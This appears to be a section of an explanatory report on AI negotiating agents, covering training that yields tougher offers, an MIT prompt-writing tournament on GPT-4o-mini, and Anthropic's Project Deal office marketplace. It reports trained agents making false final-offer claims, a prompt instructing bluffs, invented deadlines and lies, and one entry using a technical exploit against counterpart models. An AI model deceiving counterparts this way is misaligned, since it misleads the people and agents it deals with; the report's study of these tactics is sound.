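Training has clearly produced tougher offers, and trained agents sometimes support them with false final-offer claims. There is no good evidence that training has taught agents to discount such claims when they hear them. The cologne buyer tested a false floor once, but it bid low in general, and its results against the unyielding seller show that it could still concede to a firm opponent.

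A better test would train buyers against a mixture of honest and bluffing sellers, and tell them how common each kind is. If every seller calls 55 final and a refused counter-offer ends the talks, the buyer should counter at 50 when 20% of sellers truly can't go lower, but pay 55 when 60% can't. A buyer that has learned to discount final-offer claims according to how often they are bluffs would counter in the first case and pay in the second, while one that has only learned to make tough offers would counter in both.

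## Tournaments and a real marketplace: does hard bargaining pay

A tactic that works on one opponent can fail on others. GPT-4's gains from feigned desperation came from games against an ordinary GPT-4, and the cologne buyer learned to bargain against a single seller. A tournament gives a broader test because it averages each agent's results over opponents that range from pushovers to stubborn bargainers.

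In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025) ran a competition at MIT in which people wrote the prompts and one model, GPT-4o-mini, played every side. The design drew inspiration from Robert Axelrod's tournaments of the 1980s, in which experts submitted programs to play a repeated prisoner's dilemma. The competition had 278 participants, and more than a third of the finalists reported considerable or extensive negotiating experience.

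In the preliminary round, 254 agents haggled over a used table. Participants saw how their agents had done and could revise their prompts. The final round had 197 agents, 24 of them from people who had not entered the preliminary round. These agents negotiated the price of a used chair, a job contract and a rental contract in three separate exercises. Every agent met every other agent twice in each exercise, once in each role, for a total of 197 × 196 = 38,612 negotiations per exercise. The two rounds together had 180,098 negotiations.

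The organisers told the model to act as if it had never learned anything about negotiation and to follow only the participant's advice. They also told it that it could walk away. Scores depended on how much value an agent claimed, how much the two sides created together, how few messages they needed, and what impression the agent left on its counterpart. Because the impression counted, participants had a reason to write friendly prompts even if friendliness earned no money.

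GPT-4.5 scored the style of each prompt from 0 to 100 for warmth and for dominance. Warmth meant friendliness and empathy, while dominance meant being assertive or forceful, including advice on opening offers and on using an outside option. A prompt could score high on both. One researcher scored a fifth of the prompts by hand, and agreement with the model was 0.78 for warmth and 0.76 for dominance, where 1 is perfect. The scores describe what people told their agents to do, which may differ from what the agents did.

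### How warm agents earned more from worse deals

In the chair sale, the seller could sell to a shop for $40 and the buyer could buy a similar one there for $120. The surplus was therefore $80, yet only 68% of negotiations ended in a deal.

The table shows how an agent's average result changed with 50 more points of warmth or dominance. "All" counts failed negotiations as zero in the two price exercises and as 500 points in the two contract exercises, where each side could earn up to 3,500. A dagger marks estimates that could easily be due to chance.

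| Exercise | Warmth, all | Warmth, deals only | Dominance, all | Dominance, deals only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table | +$6.00 | −$6.00 | −$1.00† | +$0.50† |
| Chair | +$3.00 | −$1.00† | +$3.00 | +$4.00 |
| Job contract | +112 points | −33 points | +26 points† | +28 points |
| Rental contract | +226 points | −90 points | −17 points† | +10 points† |

Warm agents earned more overall in all four exercises, although their completed deals were worse in three of them. They made up the difference by closing more deals. Dominance had no significant effect on an agent's deal rate in any exercise. Where it helped, dominant agents got better terms.

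The chair sale shows how both styles can pay. With 50 more points of warmth, the deal rate rises from 68% to about 78%. This is a rough figure, because the published coefficient has only one significant digit and would fit anything from 73% to 82%. If an ordinary agent gains $40 from each deal, the averages look like this:

| Agent | Deal rate | Average gain per deal | Average over all negotiations |
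|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 68% | $40 | $27.20 |
| 50 points warmer | 78% | $39 | $30.40 |
| 50 points more dominant | 68% | $44 | $29.90 |

Warm agents may have got worse terms on average because they also closed deals with tougher counterparts, not because they were softer. Suppose an easy counterpart will accept a deal worth $45 to the agent, and a tough one will accept only a deal worth $25. A cold agent that closes only with the easy counterpart gains $45 per completed deal, but $22.50 per negotiation. A warm agent that gets the same $45 from the easy counterpart and also closes with the tough one averages $35 on both measures. A warm agent that gave too much away could also average less per completed deal, so comparing completed deals can't show which explanation is right.

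Dominance may also have a drawback that the deal rates don't show. When Vaccaro and colleagues added the counterpart's scores to their analysis, deals for the table were significantly rarer with a more dominant counterpart. This is hard to reconcile with the finding that an agent's own dominance made no difference, since every agent is also another agent's counterpart, unless the analysis always put the counterpart in the same role. In that case, dominance may have reduced deals for buyers or for sellers, but not for both. Negotiations also took about two more messages for every 50-point increase in an agent's dominance score.

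An earlier version of the paper, based on about 120,000 negotiations, concluded that in completed deals warm agents claimed less and dominant agents claimed more. The later version adds the preliminary round and breaks the results down by exercise. It shows warm agents claiming less in three of the four exercises and dominant agents claiming more in only two. The earlier version also linked the financial benefit of warmth to negotiations over several terms, while the later results show it in price negotiations as well. MIT Sloan's *Even AI won’t tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026), which announced the paper's publication in the journal PNAS, emphasizes that warm agents do better and doesn't mention their worse terms.

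All these effects are small compared with the differences between agents. Average gains in the chair sale ranged from $9.80 for the worst agent to $49.13 for the best. Warmth and dominance together explained about 0.2% of the variation in individual negotiation results.

### What the prompts' authors chose

People chose their own prompts, so warmth and dominance were not randomly assigned, and a warm prompt may differ from a cold one in many other ways. One entry, called Loser, consisted of "Be the worst negotiator possible" and scored zero for both warmth and dominance. If other cold prompts were also careless or deliberately bad, warmth would look more valuable than it is.

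Therapist 2.0 scored 95 for warmth and 85 for dominance, and MIT Sloan reports that it was good at both reaching deals and claiming value. Its prompt called for empathy and compliments, but also for an extreme opening offer and secrecy about its own limits. The prompt also instructed the agent to check whether it wanted the price to go up or down, which probably mattered because GPT-4o-mini could lose track of which side it was on. In one printed negotiation, a seller suggested $100 for the chair and the buyer asked for a price closer to $120.

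Among 157 participants whose prompts were compared across the two rounds, prompts became less warm and more dominant on average after participants saw their first results. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that competitive pressure caused the change. In the preliminary round, warm agents had claimed less value per completed deal but more overall, so a participant who looked mainly at the prices in completed deals could have wrongly concluded that warmth hurt performance.

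A fair test would take one prompt, add a few warm or firm sentences at random, and leave the rest unchanged. The tournament would also need more than one model. Its opponents had very different instructions, but they all ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, so a weakness in that model could affect every result.

### Final offers in the competition

A dominance score is a poor substitute for a count of final-offer claims. The agent Loser scored zero for dominance, yet as a seller it wrote that it really couldn't go lower than $200 for the chair and would rather take $40 from the shop. The claim made no sense, since any price above $40 would have been better than the shop's offer, but Loser held to $200 and the buyer left.

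The researchers' analysis of the transcripts also didn't count final-offer claims. It measured eight features of the agents' language, such as gratitude, questions, message length and hedging (phrases like "I think" or "maybe"), but not ultimatums or threats to leave. Agents with more dominant prompts hedged slightly more, using about one extra hedging phrase in every ten messages for a 50-point increase in dominance. So they don't seem to have gotten better prices for the chair by sounding more certain.

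The Art of the Deal, an agent that scored 100 for dominance and zero for warmth, had the most relevant instructions. Its prompt called for ultimatums, invented deadlines and bluffs about walking away. In a printed transcript of a chair sale, it claimed it couldn't accept less than $150, then lowered the limit to $140 and said it would take that or keep the chair. The buyer had already offered $120, which would have given the seller the entire surplus. The buyer left to buy from the shop, and the seller missed a gain of $80.

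According to MIT Sloan, other agents often walked away from The Art of the Deal, and these failed negotiations kept its earnings low. This is the competition's best evidence that ultimatums can backfire, but it comes from a single prompt that also included instructions to lie and make personal attacks. The buyer's exit in the printed sale doesn't show that it disbelieved the seller either, since it may have left because the shop charged only $120.

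A buyer made a much softer claim in a negotiation with Therapist 2.0, asking whether the seller would consider $125 "as a final offer". The seller asked for $128. The buyer repeated $125 once, then accepted $126 with a small cushion included. The seller kept bargaining and the buyer gave up its position, as theory would predict for an unsupported claim. But the buyer could have paid $120 at the shop, so it was not bargaining very carefully.

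One participant had an agent test whether an offer was firm by accepting it only after receiving it unchanged five times in a row. This is reasonable because repeated refusals to change an offer are better evidence than a claim that it is final, but an agent that follows this rule will lose sellers who leave before the fifth repetition. The agent came second for value claimed, but it also used a technical exploit against counterpart models, so its rank doesn't show whether the test helped.

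Vaccaro and colleagues promised to release all the transcripts once a journal accepted the paper. A researcher could use them to find each "final offer", check whether the speaker later changed it, and compare how much the listener conceded in its next offer with how much it had conceded before.

### Real goods in Anthropic's office

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), agents traded things that people owned, rather than an imaginary chair or imaginary contracts. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 employees in the company's San Francisco office about what they wanted to buy and sell, their prices, and how their agents should bargain. Each person had a budget of $100. For one week, Claude agents posted listings and haggled on Slack, the company's messaging platform, without consulting anyone.

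The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees then exchanged the goods, which included a snowboard and a bag of 19 ping-pong balls. The agents also had alternatives to any one deal, since a buyer who disliked a seller's price could spend the money on something else, and several buyers could compete for the same item.

Anthropic also ran three other versions of the market at the same time, but their deals didn't count. In two of the four versions, everyone had Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most advanced model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead. Because Anthropic assigned the models at random in those two versions, they allow a much fairer comparison than the competition, where participants chose their own prompts.

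For the same item, an Opus seller received $2.68 more than a Haiku seller on average, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. The median price was $12, so these differences are substantial. The estimates may be somewhat high, because Anthropic could compare prices only for completed sales and Opus may have been better at finding good opportunities.

A broken folding bike sold for $65 when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did. The buyer was the same person both times, and he had told his agent to talk like a cowboy down on his luck. In the $65 sale, the buyer's agent pleaded poverty, offered $55 against an asking price of $75, and accepted Opus's proposal to split the difference. Opus got a much higher price than Haiku despite the pleading, but one pair of sales isn't enough to tell whether the difference came from the selling agent's skill or from luck.

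People didn't notice when they had the weaker agent. They rated the fairness of deals 4.05 with Opus and 4.06 with Haiku, on a scale where 4 is fair to both sides. Owners might also not notice when their agent gives in too easily to a "last price".

### Hardball instructions and what the study could have missed

Claude read all the interviews and judged whether each person had asked for aggressive bargaining. One employee, for instance, told his agent to negotiate hard and start with low offers. Anthropic compared the results of the people who had asked for aggressive bargaining with everyone else's and found no statistically significant effect on the chance of a sale, the prices sellers received, or the prices buyers paid.

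There may still have been an effect. The table gives approximate ranges for it, calculated from the estimates and their p-values (0.43, 0.275 and 0.778). The last column shows the smallest true effect that a study this precise would have an 80% chance of detecting.

| Outcome | Estimated effect of hardball | 95% range | Detectable effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that an item sells | +5.2 points | −8 to +18 points | 18 points |
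| Price received, allowing for the asking price | +$0.95 | −$0.80 to +$2.70 | $2.40 |
| Price paid | +$0.56 | −$3.30 to +$4.50 | $5.60 |

Only about a third of listed items sold in the real market, so the study could easily have missed a one-quarter increase in sales from hardball instructions. It also can't rule out that these instructions saved buyers $3.30 per item, which is more than the benefit of having Opus instead of Haiku. These estimates are too imprecise to establish Anthropic's conclusion that the choice of model mattered much more than the instructions, though it may be true.

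The comparison between Opus and Haiku is more precise than the hardball comparison. The same item could have an Opus seller in one version of the market and a Haiku seller in another, so its quality didn't affect the comparison between models. Each person's instructions, however, stayed the same in all four versions. The repeated runs added sales but no new people, so the hardball comparison still depends on differences between 69 employees and their belongings.

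Items from aggressive sellers sold for about $6 more, but these sellers had also named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews. Once Anthropic adjusted for asking prices, the difference fell to about $1. This adjustment is right if aggressive sellers owned more valuable things. If they named high prices as a bargaining tactic, the adjustment removes part of the effect being studied. The $1 figure is also approximate, because Anthropic measured what fraction of the gap between a seller's asking and minimum prices the agent captured, not a dollar amount.

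How hard the agents bargained is also uncertain. Anthropic argues that they followed instructions well and gives the cowboy as an example, but keeping up an accent is easier than refusing a profitable offer. The comparison classifies what people asked for in the interviews and doesn't count ultimatums or walk-away statements in the negotiations. An agent could have opened low, as instructed, and never called an offer final.

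The marketplace and competition results conflict less than they seem to. In completed chair sales, 50 more points of dominance brought an extra $4, or 5% of the surplus. If hard bargaining had the same proportional effect on an item with a $20 surplus, it would bring an extra $1. That is close to Anthropic's estimate for sellers and less than half the smallest effect the study could reliably detect.
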